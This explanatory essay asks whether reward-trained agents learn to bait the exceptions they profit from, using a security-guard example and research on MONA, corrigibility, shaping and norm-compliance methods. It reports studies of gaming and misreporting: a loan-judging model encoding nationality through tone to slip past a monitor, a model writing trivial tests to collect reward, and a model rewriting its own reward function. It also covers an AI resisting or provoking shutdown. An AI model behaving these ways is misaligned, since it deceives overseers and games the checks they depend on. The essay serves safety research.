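Another skeptical argument is about what reward does to a learner. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argued that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent" by strengthening whatever computations led to it, and that people are wrong to assume a trained agent wants reward. On this account, if a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a can, the robot learns to recognize trash, pick it up and put it away. It needn't come to care about the button, because thoughts about the button didn't produce its earlier successes.

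Turner acknowledges that some algorithms provably converge on the policy with the most reward, but he thinks the conditions for this fail in practice. The agent must explore enough for the value of a distant reward to spread back to its present situation. An agent that tried every action in the real world would soon destroy itself, so real agents will leave many actions untried. He later limited the essay's argument to *model-free* policy gradient methods such as PPO, which learn what to do without using a model to predict the consequences.

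Turner's point about exploration supports the skeptic, since training can't reinforce baiting if the guard never tries it. His point about goals gives less support, because a bonus can make leaving the gate open a habit even if the guard doesn't care about bonuses. Baiting for a defense bonus is specification gaming, and in a 2025 follow-up about reward hacking, Turner distinguishes specification gaming from pursuing the reward signal for its own sake. He denies only that training generally produces the pursuit of reward itself, and accepts that specification gaming is common in language models.

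His view matters more for baits that the guard has never tried. A guard that wanted the bonus could think of new ways to invite attacks, while one with a few habits would repeat what had worked. In the comments on the 2022 essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied that training would tend to select for systems that choose actions they expect to bring reward, because a system with a sophisticated understanding of the world would do better that way than by trying to complete the task. Steve Byrnes answered that if early rewards coincide with completed tasks, an agent may come to want completed tasks instead. Christiano thought this would require reward to match the task perfectly in practice. Lukas Finnveden similarly argued that if reward always differs slightly from any other goal the agent might have, an agent that reasons about reward will keep doing slightly better.

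On quiet nights the yard is safe but the guard earns no bonus, so its reward matches restraining attackers much better than it matches keeping the yard safe. Turner's own account therefore suggests that the guard will come to value restraining attackers, which would give it a reason to want more attackers. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, argues that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they want only as a means. Restraining attackers is a means to a safe yard, and a bonus for it could teach the guard to treat it as an end.

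Planning raises a more serious problem for the skeptic. A *model-based* learner chooses actions by predicting their results. If it has learned that open gates attract people and that repelled attacks bring a bonus, it can infer that baiting would bring the bonus without ever having set a bait, so the odds of one in 100,000 no longer apply. In *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a discussion prompted by the writer gwern's objections to Turner, Seth Herd argued that more capable agents will be model-based at least some of the time and will pursue reward more accurately. His argument was theoretical, and he cited no experiment that settles it.

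Recent evidence is mixed. Turner cites an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead its Claude model step by step into rewriting its own reward function. Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. But Turner now thinks direct pursuit of reward is more likely than he did in 2022, partly because language models have already learned about reward before reinforcement learning begins. A commenter on the follow-up wrote that models such as OpenAI's o3 seem to aim to "solve the task" and sometimes try strange new approaches that training never rewarded. If so, a language model could invent a bait during deployment even if none appeared in training.

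Researchers who repeat training many times can also find a strategy that a single run would miss. *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* largely accepts Turner's claims about trained agents but holds that the people who build them optimize for reward. If each training run has a 1 in 20 chance of producing a guard that baits profitably, a team that tries 20 runs has a 64 percent chance of getting at least one. That guard may well have the highest score, in which case a team that chooses by score alone would deploy it.

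## The view that the rule can be written so that baiting does not pay

A designer can try to ensure that the guard never gains from baiting, rather than rely on training not to teach it a bait that works. The guard gains from baiting when $(q-p)(A-N) > c$. The designer can therefore lower $A - N$, the value of an attack to the guard, stop the guard from earning anything through $q - p$, its influence over attackers, or keep the reward for a fight from reinforcing what the guard did hours earlier. Researchers have developed methods of all three kinds, mostly for other problems, and few of their experiments include an attacker.

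### Charging for harm

The simplest change is to drop the bonus and penalize the guard for harm to whatever it protects. In the running example, $A - N$ is then −3. The designers of Gran Turismo Sophy, a racing agent, included a similar penalty for any collision, whoever caused it. A guard penalized this way scores higher when there are fewer attacks, so it would give up as much as 0.24 points a night to run a floodlight that cut the chance of an attack from 10 percent to 2 percent.

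A charge for lost stock can also teach the guard to fight. A lost fight scores −21 (the charge of 20 plus 1 for wear) and a won fight −1. If the charge is $L$, standing aside scores $-L$ and fighting scores $-(0.1L + 1)$ on average, so the guard will fight as long as $L$ is above about 1.1. The designer also has to make sure the guard gains nothing else from force. If it impounds a van, for example, the van should go to the police and earn the guard no credit.

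Under this remedy, the guard can only lose reward from attacks, so it may go too far to avoid them. *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) describes a self-driving car that puts avoiding collisions strictly above everything else. It stays in the garage because every trip carries some risk. The guard could similarly refuse all deliveries. Rewarding it for ordinary business would help. If a delivery raises the chance of an attack by 5 percentage points, it lowers the guard's expected reward by 0.15, so the guard will open the gate for any delivery reward larger than that.

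The guard may also strike first. Suppose unprovoked force carries a 10-point penalty and always prevents the attack. A guard that loses 3 points per attack will never strike first, even if an attack is certain. But a guard that wins only half its fights loses 11 points per attack, and so does a skilled guard that protects something with a charge of 100. Either would gain by using force on anyone who seemed more than 91 percent likely to attack.

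Finally, a guard that is penalized for recorded harm has a motive to keep harm from being recorded. Farquhar and colleagues studied a related kind of concealment in a language model that judged invented loan applications. The model summarized an application and then decided from the summary alone, earning 1 point for a right answer and losing 1 for a wrong one. The researchers designed the data so that an applicant's nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70 percent of the time. A second model monitored the summaries and penalized any reference to nationality.

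Without using nationality, the model could average at most 0.4 points per decision. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised its average above that, while the monitor found almost nothing to penalize. The model had learned to describe the same finances more harshly when the applicant was English than when she was Welsh, and then to use the tone of its own summary to make the decision. When the researchers swapped the nationalities and changed nothing else, its score dropped sharply.

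The penalty may not have caused the concealment, though. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed its sign, rewarding the model for mentioning nationality, and it still used tone. They think the original model already tended not to mention nationality. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a trained agent can get past a monitor than that the penalty causes it to. A guard's owner would still be wise to base the charge on someone else's stock count rather than the guard's own reports.

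### Charges on both sides

Two parties that both lose from a fight do not necessarily become equally careful. In *Deep Learning Agents Trained for Avoidance Behave Like Hawks and Doves*, Reddi and Vinnicombe (2025) trained two agents to cross a 64-by-64 grid on routes that put them in each other's way. Each agent received a reward for reaching the far side, a large penalty for a collision and a small one for every moment it spent on the way. The agents' positions were symmetric, but one learned to go straight and the other to step aside or wait. The one that went straight was whichever happened to find the reward first.

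Reddi and Vinnicombe compare this to Hawks and Doves, a 1973 model of animal conflict. Suppose, for illustration, that going straight past an agent that gives way is worth 10 points, giving way is worth 8, and a collision is worth −50. Going straight is then better if the other agent gives way more than about 97 percent of the time. Once one agent reliably gives way and the other goes straight, neither can gain by changing its behavior alone.

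A guard penalized for fights could learn either to give way or to make others give way. If it always gives way, intruders can learn to walk in. If people have learned to step aside, the guard may drive its robot straight at them and seldom be penalized for a collision. This second guard isn't baiting, because it does better when people move than when they attack. But it will get into a fight with the first person who refuses to move, and a rule based only on who struck first may then excuse it. Reddi and Vinnicombe do not report how many times they repeated the training, and their agents had nothing to defend, so the study shows only that agents can split into these two roles.

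### Making the guard indifferent

A designer who worries about both baiting and excessive avoidance could set the bonus so that an attack is worth exactly as much to the guard as a quiet night. In the example, that bonus is about 3.33. The guard then has no reason to bait anyone or to strike first.

The idea goes back to Stuart Armstrong's work on indifference methods, which deal with an AI that people may want to switch off. An AI that expects to lose by being switched off has a reason to resist, and one that expects to gain has a reason to get people to press the button. Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong analyzed the method in *Corrigibility* (2015). Their AI receives a correction if someone presses the button, equal to the difference between what it could expect without the press and what it can expect after it. For the guard, the matching correction is

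$$C = N - A$$

With no bonus, $C$ is 3. The guard receives 3 points when an attack begins, whether the guard goes on to win or lose. It still loses 20 points if the defense fails, so it tries to win.

Soares and colleagues noticed that an AI that doesn't care whether anyone presses the button also has no reason to keep the button working. The guard likewise has no reason to prevent attacks. The owner still loses 3 points on average in each attack, but the guard loses nothing, so it won't give up even 0.1 points to replace a broken lamp by the fence. The owner would have to reward maintenance separately.

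Indifference also depends on the bonus, $b$, and the share of fights the guard wins, $s$. The guard's net value of being attacked is $s(b + 20) - 21$, which must equal zero for the guard to be indifferent.

| Share of fights won | Bonus that makes the guard indifferent | Net value of an attack if the bonus stays at 3.33 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6.25 | −2.3 |
| 85% | 4.71 | −1.2 |
| 90% | 3.33 | 0 |
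| 95% | 2.11 | 1.2 |
| 99% | 1.21 | 2.1 |

If the designer believes the guard wins 90 percent of its fights but it really wins 95 percent, an attack is worth about 1.2 points to the guard. A bait that loses the guard 0.5 points and raises the chance of an attack by 50 percentage points then earns it about 0.58 points, for a net gain of about 0.08. A guard that keeps practicing will drift toward winning more often than the designer believes.

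An accurate average isn't enough either. Suppose the guard wins 90 percent of all its fights but 95 percent of those with people who wander in through an open gate. The bonus is then right for attacks in general but too high for those the guard can bring about. The designer could regularly recalculate the bonus from the guard's record, but the guard could then profit by fighting badly in tests and well on duty, because it would collect compensation for losses it didn't expect to suffer.

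In this case, it is safer to set the bonus slightly too low than too high, because the guard then has a mild incentive to avoid attacks. With a bonus of 2, the guard loses an average of 1.2 points per attack if its defense succeeds 90 percent of the time, and 0.1 points at 95 percent.

### A bonus that cancels out

Some designers want a bonus only to speed up learning and would be happy for it to have no effect on what the guard finally does. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 how to write such a bonus. The designer assigns each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and adds to the ordinary reward

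$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

whenever the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$. Over a run of $n$ steps, all the terms in the middle cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^n\,\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the final state has a potential of zero, the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the agent started. The agent's actions can't change that total, so the best policy stays the same. Ng and colleagues also proved that if a shaping reward doesn't have this form, there is some environment in which it changes the best policy.

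In the guard's case, ignoring discounting, the potential could be −10 while an intruder is loose, −5 once the guard has cornered him and 0 otherwise. The guard loses 10 points when the attack begins, then gets 5 back for cornering the intruder and 5 more for restraining him. It learns early in the fight that it is doing well, but the attack as a whole adds nothing to its score. If the intruder escapes with the stock, the guard also gets its 10 points back by the end of the night, so only the separate penalty of 20 makes winning better than losing.

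A typical defense bonus lacks the opening deduction. A designer may think the deduction is unfair because the intruder is the one who attacked. Many designers also want a bonus to change what the agent aims for, which potential-based shaping can't do. For the same reason, shaping can't repair a bad reward. If the guard profits from impounded vans, shaping will preserve that motive.

### Keeping the payoff away from the bait

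A designer could also leave the bonus in place and stop it from reinforcing the earlier decision to set a bait. MONA, the method that Farquhar and colleagues propose, does this by training the agent on each step separately. The reward for a step is

$$r_{\text{MONA}}(s,a) = r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later. Rewards from later steps don't count at all. The agent can still learn to act with foresight, but the foresight has to come from the overseer.

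The guard with a bonus of 10 gains 2 points a night by leaving the gate open. Under MONA, the guard loses 1 point as soon as it opens the gate, and an overseer who wants a quiet warehouse sees no use in opening it. The guard therefore has no reason to open the gate, although it still earns the bonus if someone attacks. Using the incentive diagrams of Everitt and colleagues, Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained this way has an incentive to control its present state, reward and approval, but not its later ones. The agent may still try to mislead the overseer, for example by claiming that the open gate airs the building.

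In the loan experiment, a model trained with MONA on the same rewards scored about 0.4, the most it could get without using nationality. Swapping the nationalities barely affected it. The researchers also repeated their programming experiment ten times with each method. After about 500 training steps, the model under ordinary reinforcement learning was typically writing the same trivial test ten times. Asked for a program that sorts a list, it tested only a list already in order and submitted a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA model earned less training reward but did better on tests the researchers had held back.

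MONA can also remove a trick that an agent already knows, at least in a small world, which is relevant to guards that pick up the idea of baiting from their pretraining. In the grid world with the camera, the researchers started some agents from a policy that already blocked the camera. MONA trained them out of it about as quickly as it taught new agents the intended behavior.

Farquhar and colleagues also had two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, where each could react to the other as a guard and an intruder would. They expected ordinary reinforcement learning to teach the agents to collude by taking turns winning at very low prices, and MONA to keep them competing. But the agents competed under both methods after briefly trying to collude, so there was no collusion for MONA to prevent. The researchers suspect their training setup was at fault.

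MONA also stops working if the overseer judges actions by their results. In another version of the loan experiment, the researchers fed each summary to a fixed copy of the model and based their approval on the decision it made. The model being trained soon learned to convey nationality through tone again, because the copy responded to tone. A guard's overseer could make the same mistake by approving an open gate because more captures happen on nights when the gate is open.

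The protection also depends on the length of a step. If one step covers a whole night, the guard can open the gate and catch the intruder within the same step, and the bonus then reinforces both actions. Shorter steps protect better against baiting but give the overseer more decisions to judge.

MONA's main drawback is that the agent won't learn good strategies that its overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues mention a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a blunder. An agent trained with MONA would probably not have learned it. In January 2025 they advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, arguing that people could still detect and correct most reward hacking.

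### Ignoring the guard's influence over attackers

Another method works on $q - p$. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022), Farquhar, Carey and Everitt pick out a "delicate state" that the agent should not try to influence, and score the agent only for effects that reach its objective without passing through that state. To do this, they calculate what would have happened if the agent had taken the same action but the delicate state had been as it would be under some default action.

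For the guard, the delicate state is the intruder's decision to attack, and the default action is to keep the gate shut. Opening the gate raises the chance of an attack to 60 percent, but the scoring uses 10 percent for both actions. With a bonus of 10, the open gate then scores $0.1 \times 6 - 1 = -0.4$ and the shut gate scores 0.6. The guard therefore keeps the gate shut, even though each attack is worth 6 points to it.

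*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) gives a test for the kind of incentive this removes. Suppose the agent could choose its influence on an outcome separately from everything else its action affects. The incentive exists if that choice would matter to the agent. The paper also proves that intentionally causing an outcome, under its definition, requires the same chain from decision to return as the incentives in Everitt and colleagues' diagrams. Cutting the chain therefore rules out deliberate baiting in this sense. The guard might still leave the gate open to save itself a trip, and it would not count the resulting attacks against itself.

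This approach tolerates some errors that would change an indifferent guard's behavior. If the designer wrongly fixes the chance of an attack at 20 percent, the error adds the same amount to the scores for leaving the gate open and shutting it, so shutting it still wins by 1. But the designer must hold fixed everything about the attack that the guard could exploit. If an open gate attracts clumsier intruders, the guard can still gain from their clumsiness, even when the scoring ignores any change in how many come.

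The guard also gets no credit for deterrence. A floodlight keeps intruders away by influencing their decision to attack, and the scoring leaves that influence out. Like training against attackers that strike on a fixed schedule, this scoring stops protecting against baiting if the guard keeps learning from its real rewards on duty.

### Punishing violations instead of rewarding compliance

Even if a rule is only a prohibition with an exception, a designer still has to turn it into numbers, and one way of doing so can make an agent stay somewhere it is being attacked.

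De Giacomo and colleagues introduced the *restraining bolt* in 2019. It gives an agent an additional reward whenever its behavior satisfies a formal specification. In *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (2024), Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan found a problem with using it for conditional norms. Logically, an agent satisfies "if you are at a tree, do not cut wood" whenever it is not at a tree. It therefore earns the reward at almost every step and can earn more by prolonging the run. In their experiments, agents got stuck in cycles.

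They work through a small example with a merchant who gathers goods and sells them at a market. The merchant earns 50 points for each item it gathers and 100 for each item it sells, plus a reward $r$ for each step in which it complies with the ban on cutting wood. It starts in an area where bandits attack it. It can fight its way out, or it can keep trying to escape, which never succeeds and ends the run after 15 attempts with a loss of 50 points. With discount factor $\gamma$, the merchant prefers obeying the ban to cutting wood only if

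$$r > 50 + 100\gamma^6$$

and it prefers going to market to staying among the bandits only if

$$r < \frac{50 + 50\gamma^{13} + 100\gamma^8}{\gamma^8(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \gamma^3 + \gamma^4)}$$

If $\gamma = 0.9$, the reward would have to be both above 103.1 and below 60.0, so no reward works. The merchant will either break the rule or remain under attack. If $\gamma = 0.5$, any reward between about 52 and 6,659 works, because the extra steps come too late to matter much. But the designer may already have chosen the discount factor to suit the merchant's main task.

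This comes close to baiting, since the agent does best by prolonging an attack. However, the result is a calculation of the best policy for an invented case, and the merchant gains from the extra time rather than the attack itself, so it would do equally well if it could linger somewhere quiet.

Robohub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025), an account for general readers by Ciabattoni and Neufeld, calls this behavior "procrastination". The obvious repair, rewarding compliance only when the norm's condition holds, would be a mistake for a norm such as "if attacked, use no more force than necessary". The guard would earn the reward only during attacks, so the designer would have accidentally created a bonus for defense.

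Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan instead penalize the agent for violations, using what they call *normative restraining bolts*, so neither a night without a fight nor a lawful fight adds to its score. In one test, the merchant lost 5 points for entering a dangerous area and 120 for failing to hand over its goods when attacked. It surrendered its goods in the first dangerous area, which it had to cross, and went around the second, even though the detour meant collecting fewer resources.

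The method handles an exception by refunding the penalty. In another test, the merchant lost 100 points for cutting wood but got them back if it was not carrying any, and it learned to cut wood exactly once. For the guard, the refund after an attack would have to match the 10-point penalty for force, because a refund of 12 would leave it 2 points ahead each time. Even with an exact refund, an attack still lets the guard collect the 3 points for clearing the yard.

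In 2024 the researchers had to find suitable penalties by trial and error. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2025), in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, treat each norm as a separate objective, rank the norms and calculate the penalties that enforce the ranking. If the agent learns the best policy, they can guarantee that it violates the norms as little as possible, with the highest-ranked norms taking priority. In one test, a merchant had to avoid dangerous areas and reach the market by a deadline, with the deadline ranked higher. It crossed one dangerous area because it had no other way to get there, then avoided the next although crossing it would have been more profitable. The calculation needed up to 256 gigabytes of memory even with only two norms.

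In their 2026 study, Neufeld and colleagues therefore tested many combinations of penalties to find good ones, and used neural networks to handle a larger world. They trained agents on a version of Pac-Man in which eating a ghost earns 200 points. One rule forbade eating any ghost, and another allowed eating only blue ones. The agents learned with PPO and with DQN, which uses a neural network to estimate the value of each action. The figures are averages per game.

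| Rule | Learner | Forbidden ghosts eaten | Same ghosts eaten without the rule | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ghosts | DQN | 0.009 | 3.71 | 869 |
| No ghosts | PPO | 0.005 | 3.64 | 839 |
| Blue ghosts only | DQN | 0.053 | 1.85 | 1,214 |
| Blue ghosts only | PPO | 0.024 | 1.82 | 963 |

Without any rule, both learners scored about 1,490 to 1,500. The penalties nearly eliminated violations but lowered scores considerably. The DQN agents ate only slightly more blue ghosts with the permission than without any rule (1.90 against 1.85), but a game offers at most two, so they had little room to eat more. The PPO agents ate far fewer blue ghosts than without a rule, probably because they had trouble telling the colors apart. The experiment does not test baiting, because the permission applied at all times and the agents did not have to do anything to trigger it.

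Some agents had trouble learning from a delayed penalty. One norm required Pac-Man to eat a ghost before reaching 100 points, and the penalty for breaking it came only when the score passed that mark. Agents that learned from images of the game did not perform well when this norm conflicted with the ban on eating ghosts, because they could not easily connect the penalty with the chance they had missed. A guard penalized at the end of the month for missing stock may have similar difficulty connecting the penalty with a gate it left open weeks before. The researchers suggest potential-based shaping as a possible remedy but expect it to need adapting.

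Even with perfect learning, the 2025 guarantee covers only norm violations. A guard that leaves the gate open, waits for an attack and then uses permitted force has not violated the norm against force. The designer can add norms against leaving the gate open and against feigning a breakdown, but has to think of each bait before the guard finds it. A general norm against provoking attacks would cover more cases, if someone can tell when the guard has broken it.

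## Agents that trigger an exception on purpose: Pac-Man and norm avoidance

Alcaraz proposes a test for whether an agent triggered the exception it then uses, and motivates it with the vegan Pac-Man mentioned earlier. Pac-Man's self-protection exception applies next to orange ghosts, so it can earn points by walking up to them. A guard that parked its robot beside trespassers until one of them hit the robot would be doing much the same thing. The Pac-Man example describes an incentive, but there is little evidence that any agent has acted on it.

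### What the Pac-Man agents did

Alcaraz attributes the example to Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*. None of the eight sets of norms in that paper contains the self-protection exception. The closest is a "vegetarian" set, which lets Pac-Man eat orange ghosts at any time. The paper therefore doesn't show agents approaching orange ghosts to trigger the exception. Alcaraz later pointed out the incentive to do so.

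The game takes place in a small maze with 97 food pellets and two ghosts, one blue and one orange, that wander at random. Pac-Man earns 10 points for each pellet and 500 for clearing the maze, and loses a point with every move. Touching a ghost normally ends the game, but after eating a power pellet, which makes the ghosts "scared" for a while, Pac-Man can eat them for 200 points each.

Neufeld and colleagues enforced the norms with a separate program they call a normative supervisor. Before each move, it uses deontic logic to find the moves that the norms forbid and removes them from Pac-Man's options. If every move breaks a norm, it leaves only the least bad ones. The table gives averages over 1,000 games for an agent that had learned to hunt ghosts.

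| Norms | Blue ghosts eaten | Orange ghosts eaten | Games won | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.87 | 0.87 | 90.9% | 1,608 |
| No ghosts | 0.023 | 0.02 | 90.7% | 1,210 |
| No blue ghosts | 0 | 0.79 | 89.3% | 1,344 |
| No ghosts and no power pellets | 0 | 0 | 13.9% | 28 |

Pac-Man nearly always has to be next to a ghost to eat it, so the orange-ghost exception, which applies next to orange ghosts, would let Pac-Man eat them in almost every case. It would not protect Pac-Man, because a ghost that Pac-Man can eat is harmless. The third row suggests that an agent with this exception would probably hunt orange ghosts about as often as the vegetarian one did, and nobody could tell from its behavior whether it was seeking the exception or just hunting.

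The last row shows a drawback of forbidding the step that leads to temptation, as an owner might forbid the guard to open the gate. When Pac-Man was forbidden to eat power pellets, it ate no ghosts but lost most of its games. This was partly because the agent had learned to play without the rule. When the supervisor blocked the agent's preferred move, it sometimes stood still until a ghost caught it. An agent trained under the rule might have done better.

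Two other sets of norms come closer to baiting, because breaking the ban on eating ghosts gave Pac-Man permission to eat more of them. Under the first set, once Pac-Man had eaten one ghost, it could eat any ghost for the rest of the game. Under the second, it could then eat only ghosts of the same color. Pac-Man had to get cornered to gain either permission, because the supervisor let it eat the first ghost only when it had no move left that complied with the norms, typically because scared ghosts were closing in from both ends of a corridor.

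Under the plain ban, Pac-Man ate 43 ghosts in 1,000 games. With the first permission it broke the ban 55 times and ate 97 ghosts, and with the second it broke the ban 57 times and ate 68. Neufeld and colleagues think the points from the extra ghosts influenced what the agent learned, so that it got into more situations where it could not avoid eating one.

The evidence for that is weak. Two counts of around 50 typically differ by about 10 through chance, so an increase of 12 or 14 could easily be luck. Neufeld and colleagues ran no separate test of their explanation. The explanation also requires the agent to have learned while the supervisor was running, but elsewhere they describe the agent's policy as completely decoupled from its ethical reasoning. Since the ghosts moved at random, Pac-Man could get in their way but could not lure them.

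Alcaraz also cites *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving* (Neufeld, 2024) as an observed case of norm avoidance. The paper uses the merchant from the tests of restraining bolts, again under norms to avoid dangerous areas and to surrender its goods if bandits attacked it in one. The merchant had to cross one dangerous area, and it fought the bandits there because being in the area already counted as a breach and surrendering would not have reduced the penalty. It went around the second area rather than seek another fight. After Neufeld changed the method to count how many norms each move broke, the merchant surrendered its goods.

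### What counts as norm avoidance

Alcaraz says he came across norm avoidance while testing his own agents, which drove a simulated taxi. He illustrates it with the COVID-19 lockdowns, when dog adoptions rose, partly because owners could go outside to walk their dogs. Someone who adopted a dog for that reason obeyed the lockdown rules but defeated their purpose, while people who already had a dog, or wanted one anyway, did nothing wrong by walking it.

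His definition depends on the difference between failing to comply with a norm and violating it. An agent fails to comply whenever it does what the norm forbids, even if an exception applies. It violates the norm only if no exception applies. A guard that uses force after an attack has failed to comply with the ban on force, but it hasn't violated the ban.

Alcaraz then gives two excuses for non-compliance under an exception. As printed, his definition seems to require both at once, which would be nearly impossible, because one covers exceptions with an outside cause and the other covers exceptions that arise on the agent's own path. His explanation and his examples make sense only if either excuse is enough. On that reading, the agent is excused if

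- something outside the agent brought the exception about, and the agent had no compliant way to reach its goal, or
- the agent brought the exception about while pursuing another goal by compliant means, and it could not have reached that other goal without doing so.

Under the first excuse, a guard should not use force if it could protect the stock equally well by locking an inner door, even when a burglar attacks without encouragement.

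Alcaraz traces the problem to work in deontic logic in the 1990s, including an example by Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot about the rules for a holiday cottage. In one version, the cottage may not have a fence unless the owner has a dog, so an owner who wants a fence can get a dog. If the exception instead covers cottages by the sea, the owner of an inland cottage can do little to qualify. Alcaraz credits later work in the field with explicitly separating states that an agent controls from states that it doesn't.

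One of the papers he cites, by Leendert van der Torre and Yao-Hua Tan, is titled "Deliberate robbery, or the calculating Samaritan". In the older Good Samaritan paradox, the Samaritan ought to help a man who has been robbed. He can do so only if there has been a robbery, so a simple logic of obligation concludes that there ought to be a robbery. This is absurd for an ordinary Samaritan, but one who earned a reward for each victim he helped would have a reason to arrange robberies. A guard with a defense bonus would likewise have a reason to provoke attacks.

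The cottage rules also include a different kind of conditional norm: if there is a fence, it must be white. Logicians call this a *contrary-to-duty obligation* because it applies once someone has broken another rule. A white fence is still a violation, but a lesser one. A designer could likewise treat defensive force as a lesser wrong instead of no wrong at all. Suppose the 10-point penalty for force drops to 4 after an attack instead of to zero. A guard that gains 3 points from clearing the yard would then lose 1 point overall by using force, so it would have no reason to provoke anyone just to clear the yard. It would still defend the stock, since a skilled guard loses about 7 points on average by fighting and 20 by standing aside.

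### Measuring who caused the exception

Alcaraz's agents learn several values for each action in addition to the expected reward. For each norm $n$, a compliance signal $C$ is −1 when the agent does what the norm forbids and 0 otherwise. A defeat signal $D$ is −1 while an exception applies and 0 otherwise. The violation signal follows from the other two:

$$V = \min(0,\; C - D)$$

If the guard uses force on a peaceful visitor, $C = -1$ and $D = 0$, so $V = -1$. If it uses force during an attack, $C$ and $D$ are both $-1$, so $V = 0$.

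The agent learns a separate $Q$ function for each signal. Each function gives the worst value the signal will reach after an action if the agent does its best to avoid it. $Q_D$ is therefore −1 for an action that makes the exception inevitable and 0 for one after which the agent can still prevent it. These functions don't add up the signals over time as the reward function does, because in Alcaraz's examples an exception stays in place once triggered, and a sum would make a longer route look worse just for being longer.

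The test of responsibility compares the agent's action $a$ with its alternatives. The agent is responsible for the defeat of the norm if it had some other action $x$ for which

$$Q_D(s,x,n) > Q_D(s,a,n)$$

When the agent takes an action that makes the exception more likely than it had to be, it records this. If it later does what the norm forbids, the method can use the record to count that non-compliance against it. If the agent had no better option earlier, the method does not count the non-compliance.

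Alcaraz uses these values to rank actions *lexicographically*, as a dictionary orders words by their first letter and uses the second only to break ties. No amount of reward can make up for a worse result on a higher criterion, whereas the restraining bolts described earlier impose a penalty for violations that enough reward can outweigh. He compares three rankings.

- *Lex* first minimizes violations, then minimizes non-compliance for which the agent is responsible, and only then maximizes reward.
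- *Lex-C* adds two criteria before reward. The agent should reach as many of its goals as possible, and among the ways of doing so it should prefer the most compliant.
- *Lex-O* uses the same order as Lex-C but drops the charge if the agent triggered the exception on an otherwise compliant path to some other goal.

Lex requires no information about the agent's goals, but the other two require someone to label the states in which the agent achieves each goal.

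### Six small tests

Alcaraz built six test worlds by combining three yes-or-no questions: whether the agent itself triggers the exception, whether it has a fully compliant route to its goal, and whether it has a second goal that it can reach only by triggering the exception. He left out two of the eight possible combinations because they make no sense.

In the first two worlds, a self-driving car may use the pavement only if something blocks the road. The road is blocked in both, but the second also has a longer way around. In the next two, an agent in a smart electricity grid may buy from the national grid only if it has drawn less than it needs from a shared pool. The agent can draw too little on purpose, buy cheap energy and store it until prices rise. In the last two, a tram may exceed the speed limit only if it is running late.

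| Case | Reward alone | Lex | Lex-C | Lex-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Car, blocked road | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| 2. Car, blocked road with a detour | Wrong | Wrong | Correct | Correct |
| 3. Smart grid | Wrong | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| 4. Smart grid, sharing with neighbors | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Correct |
| 5. Tram | Wrong | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| 6. Tram at a busy stop | Wrong | Correct | Correct | Correct |
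| Correct cases | 1 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

Lex fails in the second case because the car did not cause the blockage, so Lex doesn't penalize it for using the pavement. The car takes the more rewarding route and ignores the detour. Lex-C corrects this by choosing the most compliant route to the destination.

The fourth case is a matter of judgment. The agent gives some of its energy to its neighbors, which is one of its goals, and this leaves it short enough to buy from the national grid. Alcaraz thinks it should buy, because it had a good reason for being short. Under Lex and Lex-C, it shares the energy but doesn't buy. He accepts that others may prefer that behavior, in which case Lex-C would get all six cases right.

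The column for reward alone is weaker evidence of temptation than it looks. In three of its five failures (cases 3, 4 and 6), the agent broke the norm. In case 2, it used an exception that the blocked road had created. It created an exception and then used it only in case 5. When several paths were equally rewarding, Alcaraz reported the worst one, so the three violations may partly reflect ties. An agent that avoided violations but had no protection against norm avoidance would have been a better comparison. It would presumably have left itself short on purpose in case 3, since that was the only way to buy energy without breaking the norm.

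The score of six out of six is also not an independent test, because Alcaraz took the correct answers from his own definition of norm avoidance and Lex-O applies much the same definition. The result shows that the method works as he designed it to in worlds with a handful of states.

### From the late tram to the open gate

In the fifth case, the tram is at a stop and on schedule. If it leaves now, it can keep to the speed limit and arrive on time. If it waits, it earns more reward by picking up more passengers, but it falls behind schedule. The exception then applies, and the tram speeds to make up the time. The table shows the worst value each signal reaches under each choice, with an ordinary speeding offense for comparison.

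| What the tram does | Defeat ($D$) | Compliance ($C$) | Violation ($V$) | Charged to the tram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves on time and keeps to the limit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Waits, then speeds | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Leaves on time, then speeds | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

An agent that compared only violations and reward would find no violation on either of the first two routes, so it would wait for the extra passengers. Lex also starts with a tie on violations, but it then compares the $Q_D$ of the two actions at the stop. Waiting makes lateness certain, so its $Q_D$ is −1, while leaving on time has a $Q_D$ of 0. Because the tram had a better option, it is responsible for being late, and the later speeding counts against it. Leaving on time wins on this second criterion, so the extra passengers don't affect the choice.

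In the guard's version, peace in the yard replaces the schedule, opening the gate replaces waiting, and using force replaces speeding. Opening the gate raises the chance of an attack from 10 to 60 percent, so its $Q_D$ is about −0.6, compared with −0.1 for keeping the gate shut. The guard is responsible for any attack that follows, and Lex penalizes it for using force.

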